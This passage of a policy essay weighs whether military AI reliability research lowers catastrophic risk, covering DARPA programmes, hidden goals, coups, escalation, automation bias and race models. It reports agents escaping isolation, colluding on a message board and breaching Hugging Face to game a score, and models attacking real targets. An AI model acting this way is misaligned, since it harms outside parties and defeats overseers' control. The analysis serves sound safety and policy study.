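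Advocates can reply that companies optimise for commercial tasks and leave the needs of defence unmet. An online shop, for example, does not need an assistant that keeps working while an enemy jams its network, or that moves between classification levels without leaking secrets. DARPA officially makes this argument. It describes the problems on its agenda as "underfunded and under-explored" because they "lack immediate commercial payoff", and it hopes public money will reduce the risk enough for companies to invest later. The agenda came partly from a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. The companies therefore had a say in which problems the government would pay universities to solve, which is a reason for some caution about the claim that those problems are neglected.

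The reply is still good, but it shows only that the market neglects some military needs, many of which concern adoption alone. For example, companies may have little reason to help a program recognise Russian tanks without turrets, but solving that problem would do nothing to prevent loss of control. Public funding best supports premise 3 when it goes to work that companies neglect and that also reduces catastrophic risk. Detection of hidden triggers, causal interpretability, and monitors built to contain an agent that resists all fit this description well.

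Preventing jailbreaks is a mixed case. Companies spend money on it because scandals are bad for business, but their cheapest protection may be outside the model. According to *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect safety scores because their providers' filters blocked the dangerous prompts before they reached either model. These filters work while the provider runs the model, but a thief with the weights could leave out the filter, and an army with its own copy would need to install one. Robustness inside the model is worth more to the public than to the company selling it, which is the usual reason for a government to pay for something.

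Officials may not agree that the government should pay for this research. Stassis (2026), in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*, reports that the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, places the duty to protect models on the companies. That is a reasonable view of who is responsible, but the companies will fund the research only if somebody makes them.

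### Government programmes of 2025 and 2026

DARPA's SABER programme, which concerns the security of battlefield AI, sets up a team to attack AI-enabled aircraft and ground vehicles that the forces could field within one to three years, according to ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program*. BAE Systems received one contract, worth $3.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) states that language models are out of scope. The programme concentrates on discriminative AI, which sorts inputs into categories such as tank and truck. SABER's funding therefore mainly serves adoption, even though adversarial robustness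 as a subject serves both aims. Making a drone harder to fool with painted panels makes it a better weapon, but does little to prevent a language model from helping someone with a pathogen.

CLARA, which DARPA launched in February 2026, is closer to the convoy agent. *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle 2026) describes a plan to combine machine learning with automated reasoning, so that a program's conclusions come with proofs that people can check. *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* (Military & Aerospace Electronics) lists planning a course of action and running supply chains among the example uses. A planner that could prove it never used a destroyed bridge would remove one of the commander's objections. This too is mainly adoption research. It could serve both aims if the method worked for the most powerful general models,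 but DARPA complains that developers of those models attach the reasoning to a language model as an extra, which gives weak assurance.

ExecutiveBiz's *CTC, West Point's RRC Partner on AI Security Assessment Tool* describes a smaller project at West Point, a tool that tries to steal machine learning models to find which designs are most vulnerable. This is useful, but it tests the models themselves, and protecting a frontier model's weights depends far more on the security of the company that holds them.

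AI Forge, the DARPA-led programme that the AI Action Plan asked for, matters most for premise 3. DARPA's *AI Forge* web page presents the adoption argument as a hypothesis, that research on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness "can accelerate the adoption" of AI by industry and federal agencies. An official at the National Science Foundation went further and expected it to "propel advancements in AI capabilities".

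The first agenda contains 15 challenges, and about six would clearly serve both aims: causal interpretability, tracing the decisions of agents, secure containment, intervention while an agent is running, evaluation that predicts behaviour in service, and resilience to poisoned training data. Strikingly for a military document, the containment challenge requires researchers to assume that the agent may be untrustworthy because its learned goals have diverged from what its operators intend. The evaluation challenge includes tests for deception and ways of estimating rare but catastrophic failures, so some of this money could reach work that users would not ask for. None of the 15 challenges is about guarding model weights.

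One challenge would make reliability harder to establish. DARPA wants systems that keep learning in the field and holds that the operational benefits outweigh the risks. Researchers on that challenge would try to stop an enemy from corrupting what the system learns, but testers would have to restart their count of clean trials every time the system changed.

DARPA updates the agenda every six months. The second version, which GovSignals lists on the site it hosts for the programme, adds a fourth area (assurance) and a challenge on controlling autonomous research and development. If that challenge covers AI systems that help build their successors, it addresses the risk of losing control of AI more directly than anything in the first version.

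Nearly 130 universities answered DARPA's first request for information. In late August 2026, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. A university could propose clearer explanations for operators or a search for concealed goals, and both would count as interpretability under the agenda. The kind of work that gets funded will therefore depend on which proposals the programme's reviewers choose.

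## How a reliable system can still raise the risk of catastrophe

Suppose the research succeeds. The convoy agent plans for a year without a single bad route, despite jamming and planted road reports, and the commander lets it send orders to the trucks by itself. The agent is reliable by the White House's definition, because it performs as required without failure. Premise 3 also depends on the separate claim that such a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Stability* project has separate lines of work on catastrophic AI failures and on the Pentagon's test and evaluation. Success in testing could leave the risk of catastrophe unchanged, or raise it, in at least five ways.

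### Good performance that serves a hidden aim

An intelligence service can promote a foreign spy for years because his reports are excellent. He writes them well because good reports get him promoted, and promotion gives him access to secrets. His superiors can learn a lot about his ability from his record, but they can't tell from it whom he works for.

An AI system could end up in a similar position without anyone planning it. Developers reward a system for its results, and different aims can produce the same results. Suppose training left the convoy agent aiming to direct as many trucks as possible. While officers check its plans and can switch it off, the best way for it to get more trucks is to plan good convoys, so it behaves just like an agent that aims only to supply the troops. The two would start to behave differently only when the first agent had so much authority that good planning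 no longer helped it get more trucks, and by then the commander would have handed over most of the division's transport.

Reliability makes this problem worse in one respect. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the agent has such an aim. Better road data and resistance to jamming don't change that chance. But if they lead the commander to raise the agent's share of convoys from 5 to 60 per cent, an agent with a bad aim controls twelve times as many. If the agent had been incompetent, she would have switched it off in the first month.

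Advocates can answer that interpretability and tests for deception examine a system's aims, and that an official can fund them from the same budget. That is true, but the official would then be paying for more than reliability. Advocates can also point out that evidence of long-term hidden aims in real systems is thin. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' computers, and found no goals beyond the tasks it had given them. This is somewhat reassuring, but Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed a risk of misbehaviour this serious, and a hidden aim would probably be harder to find than reckless hacking.

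### Faithful service to someone seizing power

Anyone who wants to seize power needs soldiers to hold the roads, officers to plan the operation and clerks to keep the government running, and any of them may refuse or warn somebody. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to do without much of this help. It focuses on systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as strategic planning, weapons development and cyber offence, so the convoy agent is only a modest example. But if a general wanted the division's trucks to block every road into the capital, a captain who had to plan it might at least ask why, while a reliable agent would have the movement orders ready in minutes.

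Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups describes three ways a few people could use AI to seize power. The head of an institution could make its AI workforce loyal to him alone. Someone could give a system a secret loyalty that is hard to detect, so that it serves every customer well until that person needs it. Or a few people could keep the most powerful capabilities to themselves. *AI-enabled coups*, Forethought's summary of the report, identifies the likeliest plotters as leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, including those in established democracies.

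Unreliability gives some protection here, because a plotter may get only one attempt and would be as reluctant as the commander to depend on an agent that sends trucks over destroyed bridges. Any evidence of reliability that reassures the commander will also reassure the plotter.

An advocate could reply that "performs as required" can include obeying the law. If the army's specification requires the agent to refuse to act against the legislature, an agent that obeys an order to do so is unreliable, and testers can check for this. But the buyer writes the specification. The White House's definition of steerability, for example, does not specify whose objectives a system should pursue. The Pentagon moved to exclude Claude in 2026 when Anthropic insisted on limits that covered domestic surveillance. An official who wants a system without such limits, even for honest reasons, will regard a built-in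 refusal as a defect.

Davidson and colleagues propose that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share frontier systems with several parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee frontier projects more closely and buy critical systems from several independent providers. Of these measures, only the audits resemble research that a reliability programme would fund. Buying from several providers may work better against a plot than against technical faults, because two models are more likely to share a blind spot than a secret loyalty to the same person.

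### Reliable systems on opposite sides

Suppose the army across the border has a convoy agent that is just as good. Each side has told its agent to keep 10 per cent more ammunition near the border than the other side has. One army brings up extra ammunition for an exercise, the other agent responds, and the first agent responds to that. After eight steps the stocks have more than doubled, since 1.1⁸ is about 2.14. If human staffs needed a night to plan each step, this would take eight nights, enough time for one government to call the other. If the agents could detect and answer each step in ten minutes, the orders for all eight would go out in 80 minutes. Neither agent would have made a mistake, and each could have passed its own army's tests if the simulated enemy in those tests did not react as the real one does.

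Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, calls this kind of situation a security dilemma, in which a state's efforts to make itself safer leave other states less safe. When one side automates to react faster, the other has to automate to keep up, and both may end up with less control over the fighting and no advantage. He compares this to financial markets, where programs that trade in milliseconds have contributed to "flash crashes", sudden and steep changes in price. Regulators responded with rules that automatically halt trading when a price moves too fast. States have no regulator above them, so they would have to agree on such a pause themselves. Scharre also warns that leaders could find it harder to end a war if their forces were acting faster than the leaders could decide.

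National security experts interviewed for *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), had similar worries. They warned that AI could shorten the time for decisions and make war less damaging politically. These are forecasts, and the flash crashes are evidence about markets rather than armies. But the evidence from Ukraine suggests that distrust keeps humans involved in decisions to attack. Those humans slow the decisions down, and research that removed the distrust would also remove that delay.

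Reliability can also help in a crisis. A system that rarely mistakes an exercise for an attack gives its own side fewer false alarms to react to. Scharre adds that armies want effective control of their forces, and he thinks a state can show its rivals that it takes safety seriously by visibly spending money on testing. An army could also limit how much ammunition its agent may move without a general's approval. But this would cause delays, and a commander who believed the enemy had no such limit would be tempted to remove the army's limit.

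### Trust that grows until nobody checks

Suppose that 2 per cent of the convoy agent's plans are bad, and that officers check 95 per cent of its plans and catch every bad one they check. One bad plan in 1,000 is then sent to the trucks. A year later only 0.5 per cent of the plans are bad, but the officers have found so few mistakes that they now check only 20 per cent of the plans. Four plans in 1,000 are now bad and go out unchecked, four times as many as before, even though the agent makes bad plans only a quarter as often.

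*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment on this tendency with about 1,000 adults from each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten more aircraft, with some or all of the identifying features hidden.

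In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation came from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and whether it was correct. They also varied whether they said the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing it. In the other rounds, participants got no recommendation and had to keep their first answer.

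Participants who received a recommendation changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. When the adviser was an algorithm, the rate depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. It was about 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little.

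Describing the algorithm as extensively tested raised the rate of changed answers by slightly less than two percentage points on average. The difference was larger among participants who had got every practice round right, who changed their answer about 20 per cent of the time for a tested algorithm and 16 per cent for one still in testing. The description mattered less to participants who distrusted AI in general, so assurance increased reliance mainly among people who already trusted AI.

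This is modest evidence that reliability makes operators careless. People ought to listen more to a better adviser, and some of the changed answers were corrections, so the figures measure reliance rather than excessive reliance. The participants were also members of the public who read a description of the algorithm's testing in a short exercise, so the experiment can't show how a staff officer's attention fades over a year of good plans. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair substitute because fairly junior personnel would do this task, though they suggest studying people in national security next. The real effect could be stronger than the one they measured, because their participants formed a view before hearing from the algorithm, while an officer who receives a finished plan may never form one.

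They also cite two accidents in 2003 involving the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system. Its automated tracking and its system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones failed, and three people died. The organisation's established practice of defaulting to the automated settings also contributed to the accidents.

An army can do something about this. The experiment suggests that training helps. Among participants with little confidence in their own ability, those with more background in AI used advice more accurately, at nearly 70 per cent compared with about 50. The convoy commander could also slip known bad plans into the agent's output and count how many her officers catch. Less checking does no harm if reliability improves fast enough. In the example above, the unchecked share of plans rose sixteenfold, from 5 to 80 per cent, so the division would be safer only if fewer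 than 0.125 per cent of plans were bad. Testers could establish a rate that low for plans that waste fuel, but could hardly do so for orders that might start a war.

### Harm before any army has the system

An army that checks a system at adoption assumes that the danger is not already present. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, reported that an autonomous agent system had broken into it. Hugging Face didn't know at first which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

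OpenAI explains in its technical report that it was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards turned off to measure their full ability. It had intended to keep the agents off the internet. No model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. Agents looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up. They exploited a flaw in the server that supplied their software, reached the internet, found exposed login details there and used them to break into parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

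According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked, while OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to the tasks. On either account, the agents were trying to get a better score in a way OpenAI had not authorised. METR's team spent only six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents to read very long transcripts, and had to let OpenAI redact confidential details.

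Anthropic then searched its own test records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a misconfigured test environment had given Anthropic's models internet access, although the models had been told they had none. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped when it concluded the target was real.

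Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It withdrew that judgement after a longer investigation, which also uncovered a fourth incident. It now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model explained away evidence that it was on the real internet.

None of this was a catastrophe. But the agents kept working when a task was difficult, which is what users want. The commander also wants an agent that doesn't give up when a road is closed. OpenAI calls this persistence valuable but says it can amplify misalignment. The longer OpenAI let agents reason, the more likely they were to join the message board.

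A buyer's check before adoption could not have prevented these incidents. The model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so no army would have had the chance to test it. Anthropic's incidents happened during evaluations of the kind it runs before release, so a buyer's check would have come too late.

The check might not have found the problem either. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it puts around its models in commercial products could reduce their tendency to attack outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Testers who examined the product as sold would probably have seen a well-behaved system, so an army would have learned little about how the model behaved inside the company. The check would be more useful if the army planned to remove those safeguards, for instance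 to use the model for cyber operations, and tested the model without them.

Testing can also cause harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a cybersecurity test, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

Earlier checks had a better chance of working. OpenAI's agents were leaving each other messages during training runs in May, and by late that month an internal team had noticed some of them reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led staff to the agents' message board, but the staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, and OpenAI accepts that some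 of them could have led to an earlier response. The Decoder reports that METR now wants independent researchers to investigate such incidents and examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would deal with the cause.

Anthropic's later experiments suggest that better tests would help too. Once Anthropic knew what to look for, it built a simulation in which Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 per cent of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well these results predict behaviour outside a simulation.

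Advocates could therefore ask the Pentagon to use its power as a customer earlier, by writing contracts that require suppliers to contain models during training, report incidents and admit outside investigators. DARPA's research on containment could help the companies comply. But these conditions would have to cover models that the Pentagon isn't buying, and an official who wants a working convoy agent by spring has little reason to ask for such conditions.

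### An ordinary error that starts a catastrophe

A catastrophe could also begin with a simple mistake. Suppose that during a crisis the convoy agent misreads a map reference and sends 80 truckloads of ammunition to the border instead of to a depot 100 kilometres behind it. The government on the other side takes this for the start of an attack and fires first. The agent has made the same sort of error as when it chose the destroyed bridge, but the consequences are worse because this one happened at the border.

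Scharre warns that armies in a hurry could field AI systems before fully testing them, and that the resulting accidents could cause unintended escalation. He gives an example from before AI. Under schedule pressure, the developers of the V-22 Osprey, a tiltrotor aircraft, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect. That effect later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people, and the Pentagon continued with the aircraft. Running the other 70 tests might have saved those lives and given the military a better aircraft sooner.

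In such cases premise 3 is true. Trials with garbled map references might well reveal the convoy agent's fault, and the commander would want it corrected even if she never thought about war, because ammunition in the wrong place is useless. The same is true of the Patriot. If it had shot down a plane from a nuclear-armed country that was not yet in the war, the error could have led to far more than three deaths. An engineer who makes the system better at recognising friendly aircraft protects their pilots and also makes that kind of mistake less likely.

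## Whether the argument speeds up adoption and rivalry

Correcting the convoy agent's map-reading makes each mission safer, but it also gives the army a reason to order more missions. If an army's agents plan 10,000 missions a year and one in every 1,000 fails seriously, the army can expect ten serious failures a year. Suppose research then lowers the rate to one in 5,000, and the army trusts the agents enough to use them for 100,000 missions a year. It can now expect 20 serious failures a year, twice as many as before, even though each mission is only a fifth as likely to fail seriously.

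Premise 4 says that extra use does not cancel the gain in this way. If the failure rate falls from *r*₀ to *r*₁ while missions rise from *n*₀ to *n*₁, expected failures fall only when

*n*₁/*n*₀ < *r*₀/*r*₁.

A fivefold improvement is therefore offset at 50,000 missions. Economists call this kind of offset risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that American drivers responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving less carefully. It differs from moral hazard, in which people take risks because someone else will bear the harm. Here the commander is as responsible as before, and she uses the agent more because each use is less likely to go wrong.

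More AI failures need not mean more failures overall. If the other 90,000 missions would have taken place anyway, under human planners who failed as often as the old agents, then the army had 100 failures a year before the research and has 20 after it. This is the right comparison for lost convoys, but not for failures that only AI could cause, such as hundreds of agents pursuing the same hidden aim.

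### Two models of a race

Rivals may respond to safer technology too. Two formal models of races between rivals help show how, but lead to opposite conclusions about safety research.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first, so precautions slow a team down. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

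In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cost is an extra disaster risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which comes to ε/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost:

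*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team takes half the possible precautions and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With four teams, it is 75 per cent. If the two teams' enmity falls by half, the chance drops to zero. If they instead learn each other's capabilities, the chance rises to 67 per cent, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead.

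Armstrong and colleagues did not include safety research as a separate factor, but it is easy to add. If research halved the amount by which precautions lower a team's score, the score would be *c* − *s*/2. This has the same effect as doubling μ, and in the first two-team example it lowers the chance of disaster from 50 per cent to zero. This result strongly supports the adoption argument, but it depends on the assumption that somebody always builds the AI, because no team in the model can decide to wait.

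*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing for a decisive military or political advantage. Each state has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3, and in every period it can use the technology or wait, hoping to learn more. A state at level 2 can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker one that it understands better. The powerful version gives a better chance of winning but is also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can use it without risk. The payoff is 0 for winning, −*e* for losing, and −1 for a disaster, which is always worse than losing.

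In the main example, one state is at level 2 and the other at level 1, and each has a one-in-four chance per period of moving up a level. A level-2 version settles the race 95 per cent of the time and a level-1 version half the time. A state at level 2 that uses the weaker version runs a 5 per cent risk of disaster. Enmity is fairly low, at 0.3. The table shows what happens as the most powerful version becomes safer. The last column is calculated from these settings.

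| Risk of disaster per use of a state's most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait, and use the weaker version if the laggard catches up | 4% |
| 18% | The leader uses the weaker version and the laggard waits, but both use the most powerful version if they are level | 9% |
| 16% | Both always use the most powerful version they have | 17% |
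| 5% | Both always use the most powerful version they have | 5% |

Lowering the risk per use from 22 to 16 per cent more than quadruples the total risk, because both states stop holding back. After that, every further improvement helps, since neither state has a riskier option left to switch to. But in this example, even lowering the risk per use to 5 per cent leaves the world slightly worse off than at the start.

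Safety research is less likely to backfire between bitter enemies. Such states will use the most powerful version of a technology even when it is quite dangerous, so making it safer reduces the danger. According to the public abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, when competitors are not already deploying the riskiest technologies, safety research can lose some of its benefit to risk compensation, or even do net harm.

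This paper is a preliminary draft, and its numbers are illustrative rather than estimated from real races. The thresholds of 17 and 20 per cent at which behaviour changes in the example therefore do not apply to real weapons. The paper also considers only the least dangerous equilibrium in each case, where an equilibrium is a set of strategies that neither side would gain by changing alone. The main results did hold under several changes to the model, such as adding a third racer or making a disaster harm only the state that caused it.

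The two models disagree about safety research mainly because only one of them lets the racers wait. Premise 4 therefore depends heavily on whether armed forces would hold back without safety research. They did not hold back with Maven. But Stafford and colleagues note that major powers have held back from fully autonomous weapons, for fear of killing civilians or accidentally escalating a crisis. Stafford and colleagues also note that partial advances in safety might persuade governments to deploy these weapons while large risks remain.

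Their model is also a problem for advocates who promise officials a lead, because a modest American lead over a hostile and capable rival could be more dangerous than a tie. When enmity is high and the laggard's technology still has a fair chance of winning, the laggard may gamble on a version it hardly understands, because it expects to lose otherwise. If it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely and becomes more cautious. A laggard with almost no chance gives up, which is often the safest situation.

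### What human feedback did to the chatbot market

The best-known real case is training from human feedback, which began as safety research and ended up in commercial chatbots. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defended that work against the charge that it had sped up the development of dangerous AI. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

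He argues that the work was useful because researchers need a basic solution before they can study harder problems. It is hard to interest people in how human feedback might fail before anyone has made it work, and several more ambitious ideas for alignment use the same machinery. As for the harm, he thinks safety researchers are a small share of the people working on AI and contribute only a small share of its progress. He also considered human feedback less important to sales than people supposed, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He argues that companies would have adopted human feedback anyway once it mattered to them. If researchers had avoided it, he thinks people would have underestimated their models for longer and then moved faster once they noticed what the models could do. His "wild guess" was that his own work brought powerful AI forward by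 a few days.

Christiano's main critic in the comments argued that human feedback was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, which had never become a mass product. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months and set off a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had increased investment in AI by about $10 billion, mostly because of human feedback. Christiano credited ChatGPT's success to its convenient chat format, easy access and a better underlying model.

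The two disagreed less once they compared figures. The critic put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano thought this might bring forward artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work) by one or two weeks, and that the ChatGPT release as a whole might have brought it forward by one to four weeks. The critic's figure was 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the extra money to go more directly into the most powerful systems. He worried even more that large companies he considered less careful had joined the race.

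Microsoft's first Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in public in early 2023, gave them something like a test. The critic believed, from outside guesses about its training, that Microsoft had built it without human feedback. If so, the next best method had produced a chatbot that was close to unsaleable. Other commenters replied that Microsoft might just have trained it badly, and neither side could check.

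Another commenter argued that the safety researchers who developed human feedback achieved nothing if companies would have adopted it anyway, and sped up a dangerous technology if companies wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner and differently matters, and that the harm has to be weighed against the benefit. He is right, but by the same reasoning, if a year's head start on alignment research counts as a benefit, having a few weeks less to do that research counts as a harm.

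These estimates are guesses by people with strong views, and even the highest is only four months. The case suggests only that a safety technique can help a product spread quickly by making it pleasant to use, and that its developers may not foresee how quickly. Research on hidden triggers or secure containment seems less likely to have this effect, because customers barely notice it.

The case is also awkward for anyone who makes the strong claim. Rosenblatt presents human feedback as proof that alignment research makes products much better, while Christiano's defence relies partly on the claim that it made little commercial difference at the time. An advocate can use either account, but it would be inconsistent to use Rosenblatt's to win over an official and Christiano's to reassure a critic.

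### Lower standards in the name of a race

Khlaaf and Myers West think talk of an arms race is harmful because it changes how much danger people accept. On their account, a society first decides how much harm it will tolerate from a technology. Experts express that decision as a threshold, and engineers then have to show that a system meets it. Starr, the nuclear engineer they cite, thought a technologist's role in a democracy ended with estimating the risks. They argue that with AI, companies and safety organisations have also taken over the decision about which risks to accept, and have justified lower standards by citing the need to stay ahead of China.

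Khlaaf and Myers West give safety integrity levels as an example of an established threshold. These levels rank a safety function by how often it fails when needed, from level 1, which permits failure in 1 to 10 per cent of cases, to level 4, which permits it in 0.001 to 0.01 per cent. If the convoy agent were such a function, its 2 per cent of bad plans would put it in level 1, and a tenfold improvement would move it up only one level. AI companies' safety frameworks contain no comparable figures. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that some of these frameworks refer to models not causing "large-scale catastrophe" without defining a catastrophe or stating an acceptable probability of one.

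Their main military example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon created to decide how to evaluate models like those behind chatbots. They say the task force assessed general capabilities instead of applying traditional defence safety methods, and that the Pentagon followed it with a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". They also warn that military safety standards influence civilian ones, so a lower standard for a targeting system could eventually lead to a lower standard for a power station.

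This is a serious objection to treating reliability as an aid. An adviser who asks only for research money has not said how many bad plans are too many. If the research cuts bad plans from 2 per cent to 1, everyone can report progress without deciding whether 1 per cent is acceptable. An adviser who treats reliability as a gate has to name a figure, which is close to what Khlaaf and Myers West want.

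They are less convincing about who is responsible. They show that talk of an AI race has accompanied weak standards in Washington, but not that safety organisations caused them. Officials who wanted speed had their own reasons. They also treat the idea of a model undermining its own safeguards as speculation, which was easier to do in 2025, before the attack on Hugging Face.

Other critics object to race language more broadly. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that such language could encourage cutting corners on safety and make conflict more likely. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese race to artificial general intelligence and that American talk of one could help to bring it about. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against Racing to AGI* (2025) that racing is a mistake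 even for a state that cares only about itself. They say that racing raises the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and makes safety research less likely to succeed, and that the winner might not gain the dominance it hoped for.

The adoption argument doesn't need to appeal to international competition. The convoy commander needs an agent she can trust whether or not China has one. But Flournoy, CNAS, and Rosenblatt and Berg all appealed to competition. That appeal may persuade officials to fund research, but it also gives them a reason to deploy the results early.

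### What Chinese military experts say about their own AI

Rosenblatt and Berg present China as the rival that already understands the value of controllable AI. But in the best public evidence about Chinese military opinion, Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), most of the experts studied thought the United States was ahead. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and studied 59 that discussed obstacles. People affiliated with the Chinese armed forces wrote 20 of the 59, and engineers or researchers in the defence industry wrote another 16.

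Many of them distrusted the technology itself, describing it as hard to explain, unpredictable, easy to deceive and perhaps impossible to control fully. Some worried that unreliable AI could start or escalate a war. They considered it impossible to test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face, and complained that China lacked standards for such tests. China has not fought a war in over four decades, so its forces have little combat data for training AI. Authors from one naval academy reported that some military data existed only on paper.

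Bresnick also found a Chinese version of premise 1. He reports that Chinese experts expected soldiers to lose trust in untrustworthy systems and use them badly or not at all. But they generally favoured developing military AI anyway, because they saw it as China's best chance of catching up with the United States. American officials have reasoned in much the same way.

These articles are limited evidence. Bresnick does not claim that their authors influence policy, and many of them would not know about secret projects. Censorship may have removed some opinions and softened others. His search terms included "nuclear weapons" and "strategic stability", which probably brought in more writers who worry about escalation than a general search would have. The sample ends in December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, so it offers almost no evidence of Chinese views on the language models that armies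 now use.

More recent public evidence is limited and mostly concerns topics other than control. In *China Bets Big on Military AI*, Bresnick describes China's dependence on foreign chips and questions whether its armed forces have enough skilled staff. He adds that their centralised decision-making may prevent them from making good use of AI that advises commanders. None of this measures how controllable Chinese systems are, so it does not show that the United States leads on control either. The claim that China leads in controllable AI is unproven and would have surprised many Chinese experts in 2022.

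According to CSET, Chinese experts often cite the gap with the United States as a reason to speed up their own research. A capable laggard behaves in roughly this way in the model by Stafford and colleagues. CSET advises American military leaders to weigh a system's benefits against its drawbacks before pursuing it, and gives the example of a system that would automatically track China's mobile missile launchers. But it adds that nobody knows how far China would hold back if the United States did.

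### Whether published research helps both sides

Much American reliability research will be public, because programmes such as AI Forge pay universities to do it. Chinese military researchers will probably read it. Some of the articles in Bresnick's collection were studies of how foreign militaries, mostly the American one, had developed particular AI systems.

Whether this is bad depends on what an official wants. If an American team publishes a way to stop an AI system mistaking an exercise for an attack, and the Chinese armed forces adopt it, Americans are safer because the Chinese side has fewer false alarms. An official who paid for the research to gain an advantage over China has lost some of that advantage. An official who wants to prevent a catastrophe should be pleased, unless the method persuades either side to let the system respond to attacks by itself.

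Some safety technology carries little danger of this kind because it restrains the user. Stafford and colleagues mention the locks on some nuclear weapons that prevent launch or detonation until the operator enters a secret code. Such locks make a weapon slightly harder to use in a hurry. The small program that stops the convoy agent from massing ammunition at a border also restrains its user. An army that copies it gets a safer agent and no new reason to send ammunition there. Better explanations of the agent's plans also make it safer, but they encourage the army to use it more.

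Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety work on powerful weapons until the work reduces the risk substantially, since a small improvement may be enough to tempt a cautious state. They also suggest making less powerful versions safer, so that states choose those instead. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, describe a bargain in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. In their model, both sides sometimes have reason to keep such a bargain without anyone enforcing it.

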